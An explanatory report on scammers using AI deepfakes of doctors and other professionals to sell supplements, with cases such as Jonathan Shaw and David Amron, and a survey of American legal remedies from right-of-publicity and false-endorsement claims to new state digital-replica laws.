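# Remedies for professionals whose likeness is cloned to endorse harmful products

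## How is a professional's likeness cloned and used to sell a product?

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the AI method behind most deepfakes, with "fake". *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) traces it to the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 was putting celebrities' faces on actors in pornographic films. Advertisers have since used deepfakes of professionals, especially doctors, to lend authority to products that these people have never endorsed.

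Scammers also exploit other kinds of expertise. *Deepfake videos of Norman Swan are tricking people into buying unproven supplements* (Swan, 2025) reports that scammers have used over a dozen personalities from the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, including the finance commentator Alan Kohler. CBS News reported that advertisers for a "pink salt" weight-loss diet faked an endorsement by Rachel Goldman, a psychologist and assistant professor in New York. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* covers several academics, including Marion Nestle, emerita professor of nutrition at New York University, who was deepfaked to promote health products on Instagram.

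### From a lecture to a talking likeness

Scammers clone a professional's likeness from footage that the professional, an employer or a broadcaster has already put online. Norman Swan, a doctor and ABC journalist whom scammers have copied repeatedly, asked Sanjay Jha, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, how somebody could have made the copies. Jha and a student, Wenbin Wang, showed him the process using a model they had built for teaching.

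The maker of a fake endorsement takes a video of the professional from a site such as YouTube and loads it into a program that costs a few dollars. The program first copies the voice. A few seconds of speech can be enough because developers have already trained the model on many other speakers, so the sample only has to supply what is particular to this one, such as pitch and accent. Next, the program maps the face from various angles, frame by frame. The maker then types a script, and the copied face speaks it in the copied voice.

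In early 2023, the British surgeon Karan Rajan talked about endometriosis on a podcast. Two years later, a TikTok advertisement used footage from that appearance, which Rajan recognised, and made him appear to recommend moringa capsules for high cortisol, with a link to buy them. EBU Spotlight's *Deepfake epidemic* quotes him as saying that the clone "basically does look like me", apart from some odd lip movements.

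The professionals who teach the public most are also the easiest to copy. The nutrition scientist Christopher Gardner now wonders whether his educational videos mainly help impersonators, according to EMARKETER, a market research company, and some doctors have stopped making videos because of the same concern.

### The fake Jonathan Shaw

*Deepfake technology exploited a well known endocrinologist's trust and authority* (Whitehead, 2025) describes how Jonathan Shaw discovered that his likeness had been cloned. Shaw, an endocrinologist and deputy director of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne, was on holiday in late 2024 when patients began ringing the institute about a treatment he had supposedly been discussing. He was trying to work out which interview they meant when his son sent him a link to the deepfake.

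In one Facebook advertisement, a fake Karl Stefanovic, a breakfast television host, introduced a fake Shaw. According to ABC News' *Scammers using AI-generated videos of doctors to peddle supplements* (2024), the fake Shaw said that metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, was not enough to manage the disease, and called those who prescribe it "idiots". He then recommended Glyco Balance, a supplement of cinnamon, berberine and bitter melon, which he said would stabilise blood sugar within 24 hours. Clicking on the advertisement brought up the transcript of a second invented interview, with the journalist Leigh Sales, in which the fake Shaw credited the supplement to his own institute and to government money. Other advertisements for the supplement claimed that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator, had approved it, but the TGA had never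 assessed it.

The institute took dozens of calls, some from people who wanted to stop their medication and others from people who wanted to buy the supplement. One man whom Shaw had treated for years interrupted a consultation to ask why Shaw kept prescribing a drug he appeared to have just condemned on Facebook. Janis, a buyer in Adelaide, followed consumer advice and looked Shaw up. His credentials were real, so she ordered. The company took more than A$300 from her account instead of just over A$200, set up a monthly debit she had not agreed to, and sent capsules with about a quarter of the advertised dose.

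None of these reports names a patient who stopped taking metformin because of the Shaw video. The closest documented case is David Bell, a diabetic man in a Melbourne retirement village, who stopped taking the drug after reading a fake article under Swan's name that promoted the same supplement.

Shaw himself faced legal risk. Australian rules forbid health practitioners to endorse therapeutic goods, and a doctor who falsely claims TGA approval faces heavy penalties. Shaw told Whitehead that if somebody had complained, he would have had to prove that he was not the man in the video. The institute therefore wrote to the TGA and the agency that registers health practitioners. American doctors have the same worry. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) that patients could sue a doctor over advice the doctor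 never gave.

Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the video on November 29, nine days after the institute first reported it. Ordinary complaints had achieved nothing, but Shaw recalls that the video was gone two or three hours after the institute made an intellectual property complaint. New versions kept appearing. Shaw estimates the cost in staff time at over A$10,000.

### The lipedema cream

TODAY's *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake of Her Doctor* (2025) describes how Beth Holland, an American with lipedema, bought a cream called Svelta Venastra after seeing it advertised on Facebook. Lipedema is a painful build-up of fat, in her case in the legs, that has no cure. The advertisement included testimonials from Oprah Winfrey and Kelly Clarkson and a deepfake endorsement from Holland's own doctor, David Amron, a lipedema surgeon in Los Angeles. She ordered six bottles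 for $300, but the cream did nothing. Her credit card company refunded her after she reported the purchase as fraud.

Amron (2026) testified to the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging in July 2026 that his office first heard of the video in the summer of 2025 and that several of his patients had bought the cream. For eleven days his web developer reported every version to Meta, and also reported the accounts, the companies that had registered the sellers' web addresses, and the search engines that led people there. Each time one version came down, another went up. Neither his staff nor TODAY's reporters reached anyone behind the product.

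Amron also testified that the scammers made the advertisement by splicing genuine footage of him from his YouTube channel with a wholly AI-generated likeness and voice of his colleague Karen Herbst, who heads research at his clinic.

### Clones, invented doctors and re-edited footage

That advertisement therefore contained two kinds of fake, and there is at least one more. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) treats the physician deepfake as several forms of deception. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on that article, distinguishes impersonating a real clinician, which exploits the reputation that clinician has earned, from inventing a clinician who does not exist.

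Whether a professional can sue over a stolen likeness depends on how the advertisement was made. A clone copies an identifiable person, who can object. If the doctor is invented, no professional's likeness has been stolen, so regulators, platforms and cheated buyers are left to act, however bad the advice. Amron, whose genuine footage was re-edited, can complain that the advertisement implied his approval, but a law written for computer-made copies may not cover a recording in which every frame is authentic.

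Reporters often call all of these deepfakes, and the distinctions between them are not always clear. Researchers at the security company ESET, writing on its site WeLiveSecurity, traced a "gynecologist" with 13 years of experience to an avatar app's stock library. *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches*, from the consumer group Which?, describes AI-generated medics standing in front of the logo of Guy's and St Thomas', a real London hospital, which gives the hospital grounds to complain even though no doctor has any.

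### How many there are

Nobody has measured how often professionals' likenesses are cloned. Investigators have counted only the cases they could find, and Baydili and colleagues warn against treating published accounts of doctor deepfakes as prevalence studies.

Figures for clones of real people are small and mostly come from the victims. *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, an investigation for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, reports that Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his identity. He has hung a notice outside his clinic saying that he does not sell medicine. Swan knows of four products that his clone promotes. Victims probably know about only some of the fakes, since many professionals learn of one only when a patient asks about it, according to the Australian Medical Association.

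Some counts of AI-generated doctors include both clones of real doctors and invented ones. For Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), fact-checkers searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the app's suggestions of similar accounts, and found 18 accounts of AI-generated doctors within a few hours. Several impersonated real doctors, including the orthopedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who host a podcast. Most of the 18 had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account had drawn more than 14 million views. In August 2025, CBS News and ESET documented more than 100 videos on four platforms, which also featured both real and fictitious doctors.

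The largest figures are for invented doctors. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts in English and Spanish that publish AI-made health advice and have a combined 81.5 million followers. Only 37 of the accounts pose as doctors, and the rest include supposed grandmothers and healers. In Taiwan, the FactCheck Center and the National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels with AI "doctors" and found that nearly all followed the same template. Fifteen had switched overnight from health to subjects such as welfare payments and war, which suggests that the operators care more about the audience than any particular product. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* summarises a New York Times investigation that found hundreds of advertisements with AI-generated doctors and wellness influencers, many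 aimed at older women.

### Whether viewers can tell

People generally cannot tell a cloned likeness from the real person. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI-generated voice as such only about 60% of the time. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants put human detection accuracy at 55.54% across audio, images, text and video, barely better than chance. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) reports that figure and a test by the biometrics company iProov, in which 0.1% of 2,000 British and American consumers judged every item correctly. Their confidence was about 60% whether they were right or wrong. iProov has a commercial interest in the result, but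 it is consistent with the meta-analysis.

People in such tests know that they are looking for fakes, unlike people scrolling through Facebook. Knowing the professional does not always protect viewers. Shaw's long-standing patient believed the video, and CNN's medical correspondent Sanjay Gupta told the network that fakes of him had fooled some of his acquaintances.

It is less clear how much more persuasive video makes disinformation. In an experiment on cancer prevention discussed by Baydili and colleagues, Lee and Hameleers found that people who saw a deepfake held more false beliefs than people who read the same kind of disinformation as text. The difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. Text alone can also persuade people, as when David Bell stopped taking his metformin because of a written article.

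### From the clip to the buyer

Few buyers will spot the fake, so much depends on whether anyone can reach the people who profit from it. There are usually several, and some are harder to find than others.

John Cormack, a retired doctor who worked with The BMJ on a 2024 investigation of such videos, said that making them costs far less than developing a product and bringing it to market. The maker of the video is the hardest person to identify. Supplement companies often sell through affiliates, independent marketers who earn a commission on each sale, so the manufacturer may not have made or even seen the advertisement. ABC News could not establish whether Vellec Group, which makes Glyco Balance, was involved in the Shaw video.

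The next party is the cloning provider, a company whose model or service can copy a particular person's voice or face. It charges a subscription or a small fee. It is often an ordinary business whose terms of service prohibit this use, but a finished clip seldom reveals which company's tool produced it. Maldita.es could link one invented doctor to Google's tools only because the video contained SynthID, Google's hidden watermark.

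The clip is then published from a disposable account. Rajan asked the account behind his fake, "Healthy Life UK", to stop, but whoever ran it blocked him, and the account has since disappeared. Some accounts sell no products and make money from their audience instead. TikTok pays eligible creators who have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and an account with a large following can be sold.

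The platform earns advertising revenue and is the only widely known participant. Meta took in more than US$164 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising. It also targets the advertisements. Shaw noted that Facebook has no list of people with diabetes, yet its algorithm seemed to find them. Nathaniel Gleicher, who leads Meta's work against fraud, told Swan that the company faces well-funded criminal operations that also rely on banks, warehouses, outside websites and payment systems, and that all of these would have to act together. His point about banks and payment companies is fair, but they don't show the advertisement to the patient.

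Sellers collect the purchase price and sometimes much more, as Janis discovered. Reporters have come closest to identifying them in the Glyco Balance case. The ABC's programme 7.30 linked the supplement and a related weight-loss product to three registered companies with offices in Christchurch and on the Gold Coast, apparently connected to a business based in the United States. The sole registered director of one denied having anything to do with it. More often, sellers are harder to trace. Chen looked up three online shops that sold the same products under the name of the Taiwanese eye specialist Da-Wen Lu. Their web addresses were registered for a single year, in Shanxi, Fujian and Arizona, and all three used a privacy service that hid the owner. Yoav Keren, whose company BrandShield tracks down counterfeiters for the drug industry, told TODAY that many such products can be traced only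 to shell companies in East Asia.

The buyer loses money and perhaps months of proper treatment, but has evidence the professional lacks: a parcel, a receipt, and a bank statement naming the payee.

### The legal terms

The main remedies a court can give an impersonated professional are damages and an injunction. *Damages* are money the defendant must pay for the harm done. An *injunction* is an order to do something, such as take down an advertisement, or to stop doing something. A defendant who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. Judges can grant a temporary injunction before the trial, which matters when a campaign lasts only a few weeks.

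An American professional has two long-established claims against whoever made or ran the advertisement. The first is for violating the *right of publicity*, the right under state law to control the commercial use of one's name, image, voice or likeness. The second is for *false endorsement* under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, when an advertisement misleads buyers about a person's approval of a product. Courts in countries such as Germany and India apply broader *personality rights*, which protect a person's dignity and identity as well as the market value of that identity. In philosophy, Kirkpatrick similarly argues that a deepfake can wrong someone even if it does no harm, because it takes away their authority over their own image. Legislators have recently added the term *digital replica* for a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

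If the advertiser is anonymous, the professional can file a *John Doe suit*, a lawsuit against defendants the plaintiff cannot yet name. Plaintiffs usually file one to get court orders that make a platform disclose who the defendants are.

Under *notice and takedown*, a platform must remove a specific item after a valid complaint about it. A *stay-down duty* also requires the platform to find and remove other copies and close variants without a new complaint, which is what Amron's web developer needed during those eleven days. A platform can do this with *likeness matching*, in which software compares uploads with the stored face or voice of an enrolled person. In the United States, *Section 230* shields online services from most liability for content that others supply.

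The main term for the cloning provider is *consent verification*, a check that the person whose voice or face a customer wants to copy has agreed to it. For instance, the provider might ask that person to read a sentence aloud, then check that the reading matches the uploaded voice.

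## What can an impersonated professional sue for under existing American law?

Suppose a Facebook advertisement shows a Los Angeles knee surgeon, known to patients and colleagues but not to the public, recommending capsules that supposedly regrow cartilage. Whoever made it cloned her face and voice from a lecture that her hospital had put on YouTube. She has up to four claims, all older than AI, against the people who made the advertisement or sold the capsules: violation of her right of publicity, false endorsement, defamation and copyright infringement.

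### The right of publicity

*Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) dates this right to the early 1900s. Almost every state now recognises it for living people, either by statute or in judge-made common law. The right applies whatever technology the defendant used.

California recognizes a right of publicity under both common law and statute. Under the common law, the surgeon must prove that the defendant used her identity, gained some advantage from it, did not have her consent, and injured her as a result. Here, the seller used her face in an advertisement for capsules without asking her. Her injury might be lost patients, staff time spent answering calls, or distress. The defendant's advantage need not be commercial, so a doctor can also sue someone who uses a clone of her to build an audience but sells nothing.

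California's statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, is narrower than the common-law claim, which does not require knowledge. The statute covers anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising without consent. A supplement manufacturer could answer that an affiliate made the advertisement without its knowledge. But the statute defines a photograph to include moving pictures, so a doctor whose genuine footage was re-edited, as David Amron's was, can sue under it even if no frame is synthetic.

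New York's highest court refused in 1902 to recognise a right to stop others from using one's likeness in advertising, and legislators created one the next year. Section 50 of the Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue for an injunction and damages, and also covers the voice. Rothman counts Lehrman v. Lovo, a 2025 case against a voice-cloning company, among the first decisions to apply the New York law to AI clones. An impersonated professional would have to act quickly in New York, which allows only one year to sue, compared with two in California.

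### How the law came to protect a voice

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford commercial. Her manager refused. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler thought she had made the commercial.

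In Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that section 3344 of California's Civil Code did not help Bette Midler because the voice in the commercial belonged to another singer, Ula Hedwig. But it also held that an advertiser commits a tort under California common law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

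Tom Waits refused on principle to make commercials. In 1988 an agency working for Frito-Lay hired a singer who could imitate his gravelly voice for a Doritos radio advertisement. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation, more than half of it for injury to his feelings, and $2 million in punitive damages. In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992) the Ninth Circuit upheld those sums. The court also agreed that imitating a celebrity's voice can amount to false endorsement, but it cancelled a separate $100,000 award on that claim because Waits had already been compensated for the same harm.

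These cases give little help to a surgeon if the advertiser copies only her voice, because it is not widely known. She could argue that a clone differs from Hedwig's imitation of Midler because software derived it from recordings of her own voice. The judges in Midler had no reason to consider that argument, and it is uncertain whether it would succeed under the present text of section 3344.

California's governor signed SB 1111 on September 30, 2026, and the law should take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), a "voice or likeness" under section 3344 will include a digital replica, whether it shows a performance that never took place or a genuine one that someone has fundamentally altered. The surgeon will have to be identifiable, but her voice need not be famous. The bill also removes a presumption that helped employers who used an employee's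 picture incidentally in an advertisement.

### False endorsement

To win under the Lanham Act, the surgeon must show that the seller used her identity in commerce, that buyers were likely to be confused about whether she approved the product, and that she has a commercial interest in her identity.

A genuine picture can be enough for a claim to proceed. Samet, Esquenet and Smith (2023) describe a case brought by the rapper 50 Cent, who had posed for a photograph with the owner of a Florida medical spa in front of a backdrop covered with the spa's name. He said the owner then posted the picture as if 50 Cent were endorsing the business. The judge refused to dismiss his claims, which included false endorsement, but did not decide whether the spa was liable.

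A professional can easily show confusion if a patient like Beth Holland testifies that she bought the product because her own doctor seemed to recommend it. A commercial interest is harder to show because, as Rothman explains, courts usually confine the claim to people who sell goods or services associated with their identity. The claim will usually fail for someone whose identity has no commercial value.

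### Does the professional have to be famous?

Scammers often choose professionals who are not famous. *Criminals impersonate doctor with deepfake ads, sell supplements. Could you tell?* (Sullivan, 2026) describes the case of Maurice Sholas, a New Orleans doctor who treats children with spina bifida and serious injuries. A deepfake of him promoted supplements to Black consumers. Most of them had probably never heard of him, but the scammers needed only his profession and credentials.

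Professionals seldom need a commercially valuable identity to sue for a violation of their right of publicity. California's common law does not require one, and most states allow ordinary people to sue. A minority of states do require one, but mainly when somebody sues on behalf of a dead person. Rothman worries that ordinary people may find their damages hard to prove, and some states offer neither a minimum award nor legal fees.

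For false endorsement, it matters whether the professional sells anything under her own name. A surgeon in private practice has a good argument that she does, because she sells operations and patients choose her for her reputation. The Ninth Circuit also considers how well the product's intended buyers know the plaintiff and how closely her reputation relates to the product. A knee surgeon shown in an advertisement for joint capsules has a strong argument on the second point even if few viewers had heard of her. A salaried hospital pharmacist or a government scientist would have more difficulty, because neither normally sells anything under their own name.

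### Defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone, made to other people, that damages that person's reputation. The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant was at fault. Carelessness is generally enough if the plaintiff is a private person, but a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A surgeon who often appears in the media might count as a public figure on medical questions. The stricter standard should rarely defeat her claim against the person who made the fake video, because that person knew she had never spoken the words.

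In a defamation claim, the false statement is that the professional said the words in the advertisement. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the Supreme Court accepted that an invented quotation can be defamatory. She must still show that the endorsement harms her reputation. A mild recommendation of a vitamin might not, but if she seems to promise that capsules regrow cartilage, she looks dishonest or incompetent to patients and colleagues. Jonathan Shaw would have had an even stronger case, because the fake version of him called doctors "idiots" for prescribing a standard diabetes drug.

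American courts have long treated defamatory statements that injure people in their profession as especially harmful. In many states, a professional defamed in this way can recover damages without proving a particular financial loss. This helps a salaried surgeon who has lost no income but has to explain herself to her hospital. She also does not have to show that her likeness has commercial value. In California and New York, she generally has only one year to sue.

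### Copyright in the source footage

Copyright protects a recording but not the face or voice in it, so the surgeon can sue for infringement only if she owns the footage. She probably does if she filmed the lecture herself, but if the hospital, a conference or a broadcaster filmed it, that organisation probably owns the footage and would have to bring the claim.

She must also show that the advertisement copied the footage. This is simple if the maker kept the original video and changed only the lips and sound. If the software learned her face from the lecture and generated a new scene, the finished advertisement may contain nothing from the recording. She could still sue over copies made in the process, but that copying is harder to prove.

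An American copyright owner must register the work with the Copyright Office before suing. The owner can normally get statutory damages of up to $30,000 for each work, or $150,000 for wilful infringement, only if they registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Few surgeons register their lectures, so for most professionals copyright is more useful for getting a video removed than for winning money.

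Copyright can also defeat a claim by the person in the recording. In Laws v. Sony Music (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a singer could not use her right of publicity to stop the licensed reuse of her own recording. A supplement seller who took a video from YouTube has no licence and cannot use this defence. But if a surgeon let a production company reuse her footage without restriction, the company might license it to an advertiser. Rothman calls deepfakes made this way "deceptively-authorized", because someone had legal permission but the person depicted never agreed to that use.

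### What the claims are worth

Section 3344 entitles the surgeon to $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater. She can also recover the seller's profits from using her likeness, except any already counted in her actual damages. The court may add punitive damages, and the loser must pay the winner's legal fees. Legislators passed the statute in 1971 to make such suits practical for people who were not celebrities.

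An impersonated surgeon should expect a single $750 minimum for an advertising campaign, however often Facebook showed the advertisement. In Miller v. Collectors Universe (2008), a company had put Miller's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity for memorabilia without his consent. At $750 a certificate, he would have received more than $10.5 million, but the California Court of Appeal held that he had one claim for the whole course of conduct, worth a single $750 minimum. Two doctors cloned in the same advertisement could each claim the minimum, since each has a separate right.

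The profits could be worth much more. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $300 for the capsules, the price Holland paid for her cream. The surgeon has to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the use of her likeness, which is at most $300,000. The seller must then prove its deductible expenses. If it proves $200,000, the remaining profit is $100,000, and it may try to exclude profit from sales that had nothing to do with her. A seller who never comes to court proves no expenses, but the surgeon then needs someone else, such as a payment company, to supply the sales figures.

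Actual damages are likely to be modest. Midler and Waits could point to what advertisers would have paid them, but a surgeon who has never endorsed a product has no such fee to cite. She can claim for lost patients, staff time and in some cases distress. The rule on attorney's fees may therefore decide whether a lawyer will take the case. The rule also puts her at risk, because if she sues the wrong company and loses, she could owe that company's attorney's fees.

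New York's Section 51 allows damages, and punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly, but sets no minimum and does not make the loser pay legal fees. The Lanham Act lets a court award damages and the seller's profits, but legal fees only in exceptional cases. Rothman notes that Alabama's publicity statute provides $5,000 in statutory damages, nearly seven times California's minimum.

### A faster order to stop

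A professional whose likeness is already being used to sell a harmful product needs a court order before trial. California courts could issue temporary orders before SB 683 took effect on January 1, 2026, but JD Supra's *California's Updated Right of Publicity Statute Provides Increased Protection and Expedited Relief* explains that the law set no deadline for obeying one in a publicity case. SB 683 added a deadline. The current text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, expressly allows a person to seek an injunction or a temporary restraining order. If the judge orders the defendant to remove the likeness or stop publishing it, the defendant must do so within two business days of receiving the order, unless the order sets a different time.

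The two days begin only when the defendant is served with the order, and a lawyer must first prepare the application and persuade a judge. This could work well against an American supplement company with a registered office, but there may be nobody to serve if the defendant is an anonymous account that soon disappears. The statute also exempts the owners of advertising media unless they knew the use was unauthorised. Whether the surgeon can get an order that binds the platform itself depends partly on Section 230.

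### Do the old claims fit deepfakes?

Goodyear argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that most existing claims either fail to stop a deepfake from spreading or address the wrong injury. Defamation and emotional distress claims fit the injury, which is to a person's dignity and reputation, but Section 230 generally prevents victims from using them against platforms. Section 230 doesn't block copyright and trademark claims, but these protect recordings and commerce rather than dignity. Goodyear thinks the right of publicity could protect dignity and be used against platforms if courts treated it as intellectual property, outside Section 230, and stopped confining it to commercial uses.

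Rothman argues that people calling for new laws have overlooked many longstanding claims already available to victims of unauthorised deepfakes, whether or not they are famous. She thinks new bills could make matters worse by allowing companies to acquire broad rights over someone's digital replica. But she does not think existing law is complete. Rules vary by state, damages can be hard to prove, and courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms against right-of-publicity claims.

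Despite their disagreement, Goodyear's and Rothman's accounts both give the surgeon a claim over a fake advertisement. Goodyear objects to limiting the right of publicity to commercial uses because of deepfakes such as sexual images, but he accepts that even a narrow right covers commercial advertisements. Both scholars recognize that a right against the person who made the fake does little good if the fake keeps circulating, and Rothman warns that laws victims cannot enforce will have little effect.

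### Suing someone whose name she does not know

If the surgeon cannot identify the seller, she can file a John Doe suit. She can bring her Lanham Act and state claims together in federal court, but the parties there normally cannot demand evidence from anyone until they have met to plan the case. She cannot meet an unknown defendant, so she asks the judge for permission to send early subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence or testimony. Because people have a right to speak anonymously, many courts first ask whether the claim has substance. A fabricated video of her selling capsules should satisfy them.

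The professional would send subpoenas to Meta for the advertising account's details, to the company that registered the shop's web address, and to the payment company named on a buyer's bank statement. Federal privacy law generally prevents a platform from handing over private messages in a civil case, but lets it disclose names, email addresses, login records and payment details. The account holder may receive notice and can ask the judge to block the subpoena. Often the response provides only another lead that requires another subpoena, such as an internet address or a company formed by an agent.

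Once the professional has the seller's name, she adds it to the complaint and serves the papers. If the seller is in China, she must normally have them translated and send them through China's designated authority under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court documents abroad. This can take many months. The treaty does not apply if she cannot find the seller's address, and a judge may then allow her to serve the papers by email.

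A seller who ignores the suit risks a default judgment, which a court can enter without a trial. The judge will generally accept the surgeon's account of what the seller did, but the surgeon must still prove how much she is owed. The court must also have *personal jurisdiction*, meaning authority over the seller. Selling and shipping the capsules to Californians would usually provide it.

An impersonated surgeon who wins a default judgment against a foreign seller still has to collect it, and courts abroad may refuse to enforce it. Her best chance is to collect from funds the seller keeps with an American bank, marketplace or payment company. Trademark owners regularly persuade the federal court in Chicago to freeze online sellers' accounts before the sellers learn of the suit, and later collect from those accounts. The surgeon could ask for a similar freeze under the Lanham Act, but she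 would have to find the accounts before the seller emptied them.

Nobody appears to have counted how many John Doe suits over fake endorsements fail at each stage. The usual obstacles are probably identifying the seller and collecting damages. Many sellers hide their owners, as the shops using Da-Wen Lu's name did, and a shell company may have a name and an address but no money. Even celebrities who can afford lawyers and investigators have had to start by suing unknown defendants. In 2019, Sandra Bullock and Ellen DeGeneres sued a hundred unnamed defendants over invented endorsements of beauty products, claiming, among other things, a violation of their right of publicity (Manatt, *Bullock, DeGeneres Fight ‘Celebrity Endorsement Theft Industry’*). No recovery seems to have been reported.

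### Who has actually sued?

There is no known American case in which a doctor sued the maker or seller of a deepfake advertisement, or recovered money from one through a judgment or settlement, though a case in a local court could have gone unnoticed. Embarrassment may keep some victims quiet, and John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Axios that it probably makes impersonation look rarer than it is. The cost of suing an unknown seller for modest damages explains the lack of known lawsuits at least as well.

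The closest known case is that of DeAndrea Salvador, a North Carolina state senator who founded an organisation that works on renewable energy. In 2018 she gave a TED Talk about making energy affordable for low-income American families. Courthouse News' *North Carolina state senator sues over AI-manipulated ad* (2025) reports that DM9, a Brazilian advertising agency, used footage of the talk in a campaign for Consul, a Whirlpool appliance brand. Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (2025) reports that the advertisement added a line about São Paulo in what seemed to be her voice. The Cannes Lions advertising festival awarded the advertisement a Grand Prix but withdrew it after an investigation. DM9 apologised and removed its chief creative officer.

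Salvador sued Whirlpool and Omnicom, the agency's parent company, in federal court in North Carolina in August 2025. Her claims include misappropriation of her likeness, violation of the Lanham Act, unfair trade practices and defamation. Unlike most impersonated doctors, she knew who had made the advertisement, had defendants who could pay, and had the agency's public admission of serious problems with its work.

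Even so, by May 2026, nearly nine months after Salvador sued, the court had not considered whether the advertisement was unlawful. The defendants argued that a North Carolina court had no jurisdiction over them because the advertisement was aimed at Brazilians and neither Whirlpool nor Omnicom is headquartered in the state. Salvador answered that the campaign had circulated internationally, including at Cannes. Hoodline's *Charlotte Senator Snags Early Win In AI Deepfake Ad Showdown* (2026), a local news report written with AI assistance, says that the judge allowed her to request certain documents and question up to five witnesses about jurisdiction. The judge refused to let her add more facts to her complaint and had not yet decided whether to dismiss the case.

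## What do the new laws on cloned voices and faces add?

The Los Angeles surgeon already has claims against whoever advertised joint capsules with her cloned face and voice. But older law gives little protection to a voice that is not famous, a California court may award her as little as $750, and courts disagree about whether she can bring a right-of-publicity claim against Facebook. Since 2024, several states have extended their laws to cloned voices and faces. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would also raise the minimum award and require platforms to act on complaints, but Congress has not passed it.

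### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, added the voice to the state's right of publicity. The 1984 statute had protected only a person's name, photograph and likeness.

Legislators wrote the act with musicians in mind, but it protects every individual. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular person, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The voice does not have to be famous, as it did in Bette Midler's case. A surgeon would only need to show that people can tell the voice is meant to be hers, which is easy if the advertisement also shows her face and name. If it is a radio spot that never names her, she might need patients or colleagues to testify that they recognised her voice.

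The act lets her sue anyone who knowingly uses her voice or likeness to advertise goods. She can also sue anyone who makes either available to the public knowing she did not authorise it, even if that person advertises nothing. Another provision targets the makers of cloning tools.

The person whose voice or likeness was copied can sue, and so can a record company that has an exclusive contract with a musician. Hospitals and universities have no similar right to sue for their staff. Jonathan Shaw's institute did much of the work to fight the deepfake of him, but a Tennessee hospital in the same position would need the doctor to bring the claim.

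A successful plaintiff can get an injunction, actual damages and the defendant's profits. The law sets no minimum award, so a doctor who cannot prove a financial loss or find the seller's accounts might recover less than in California. A surgeon from another state would also have to persuade a court that Tennessee law applies, perhaps by showing that the seller shipped capsules to buyers there.

### Which other state laws help?

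Many of the laws that mention digital replicas don't help a living doctor whose likeness is used in a fake advertisement. Performers' unions campaigned for several of these laws, and actors mainly worried that studios would use replicas to replace them or to recreate dead stars.

| Law | What it covers | Does it help a living professional in a fake advertisement? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Right of Publicity Act, as amended from January 2025 | Use of a person's identity in advertising, and knowing distribution of an unauthorised digital replica | Yes, with a minimum award of $1,000 |
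| Utah's Abuse of Personal Identity Act, as amended in 2025 | Advertisements that imply a person's endorsement, including with an AI imitation | Yes |
| California Civil Code section 3344, as amended from January 2027 | Use of a person's voice or likeness, including a digital replica, in advertising | Yes, with a minimum award of $750 |
| California's AB 1836 (2024) | Digital replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings | No |
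| New York Civil Rights Law section 50-f | Commercial use of dead people's identities and digital replicas of dead performers | No |
| California's AB 2602 and a similar New York law (both 2024) | Contracts that let a company use a digital replica instead of the performer | No, unless the dispute is over a contract she signed |

Illinois's amendment applies even outside advertising. It defines a digital replica as a computer-made representation that a reasonable person would believe is the individual, in a recording in which the individual did not perform. The surgeon could therefore sue someone who knowingly spreads the fake video even if that person does not sell the capsules, as she could in Tennessee. Utah's statute is the closest fit for a fake endorsement because it focuses on whether an advertisement implies that a person approves of the product. She would not have to argue about whether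 her identity has commercial value.

Some states have also added criminal penalties. In 2025 Pennsylvania made it an offence to create and distribute a forged digital likeness with intent to defraud or injure someone, and the offence can be a felony when the purpose is fraud. A prosecutor can use search warrants, which a private plaintiff cannot get, but the prosecutor, not the victim, decides whether to bring a case.

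### The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images

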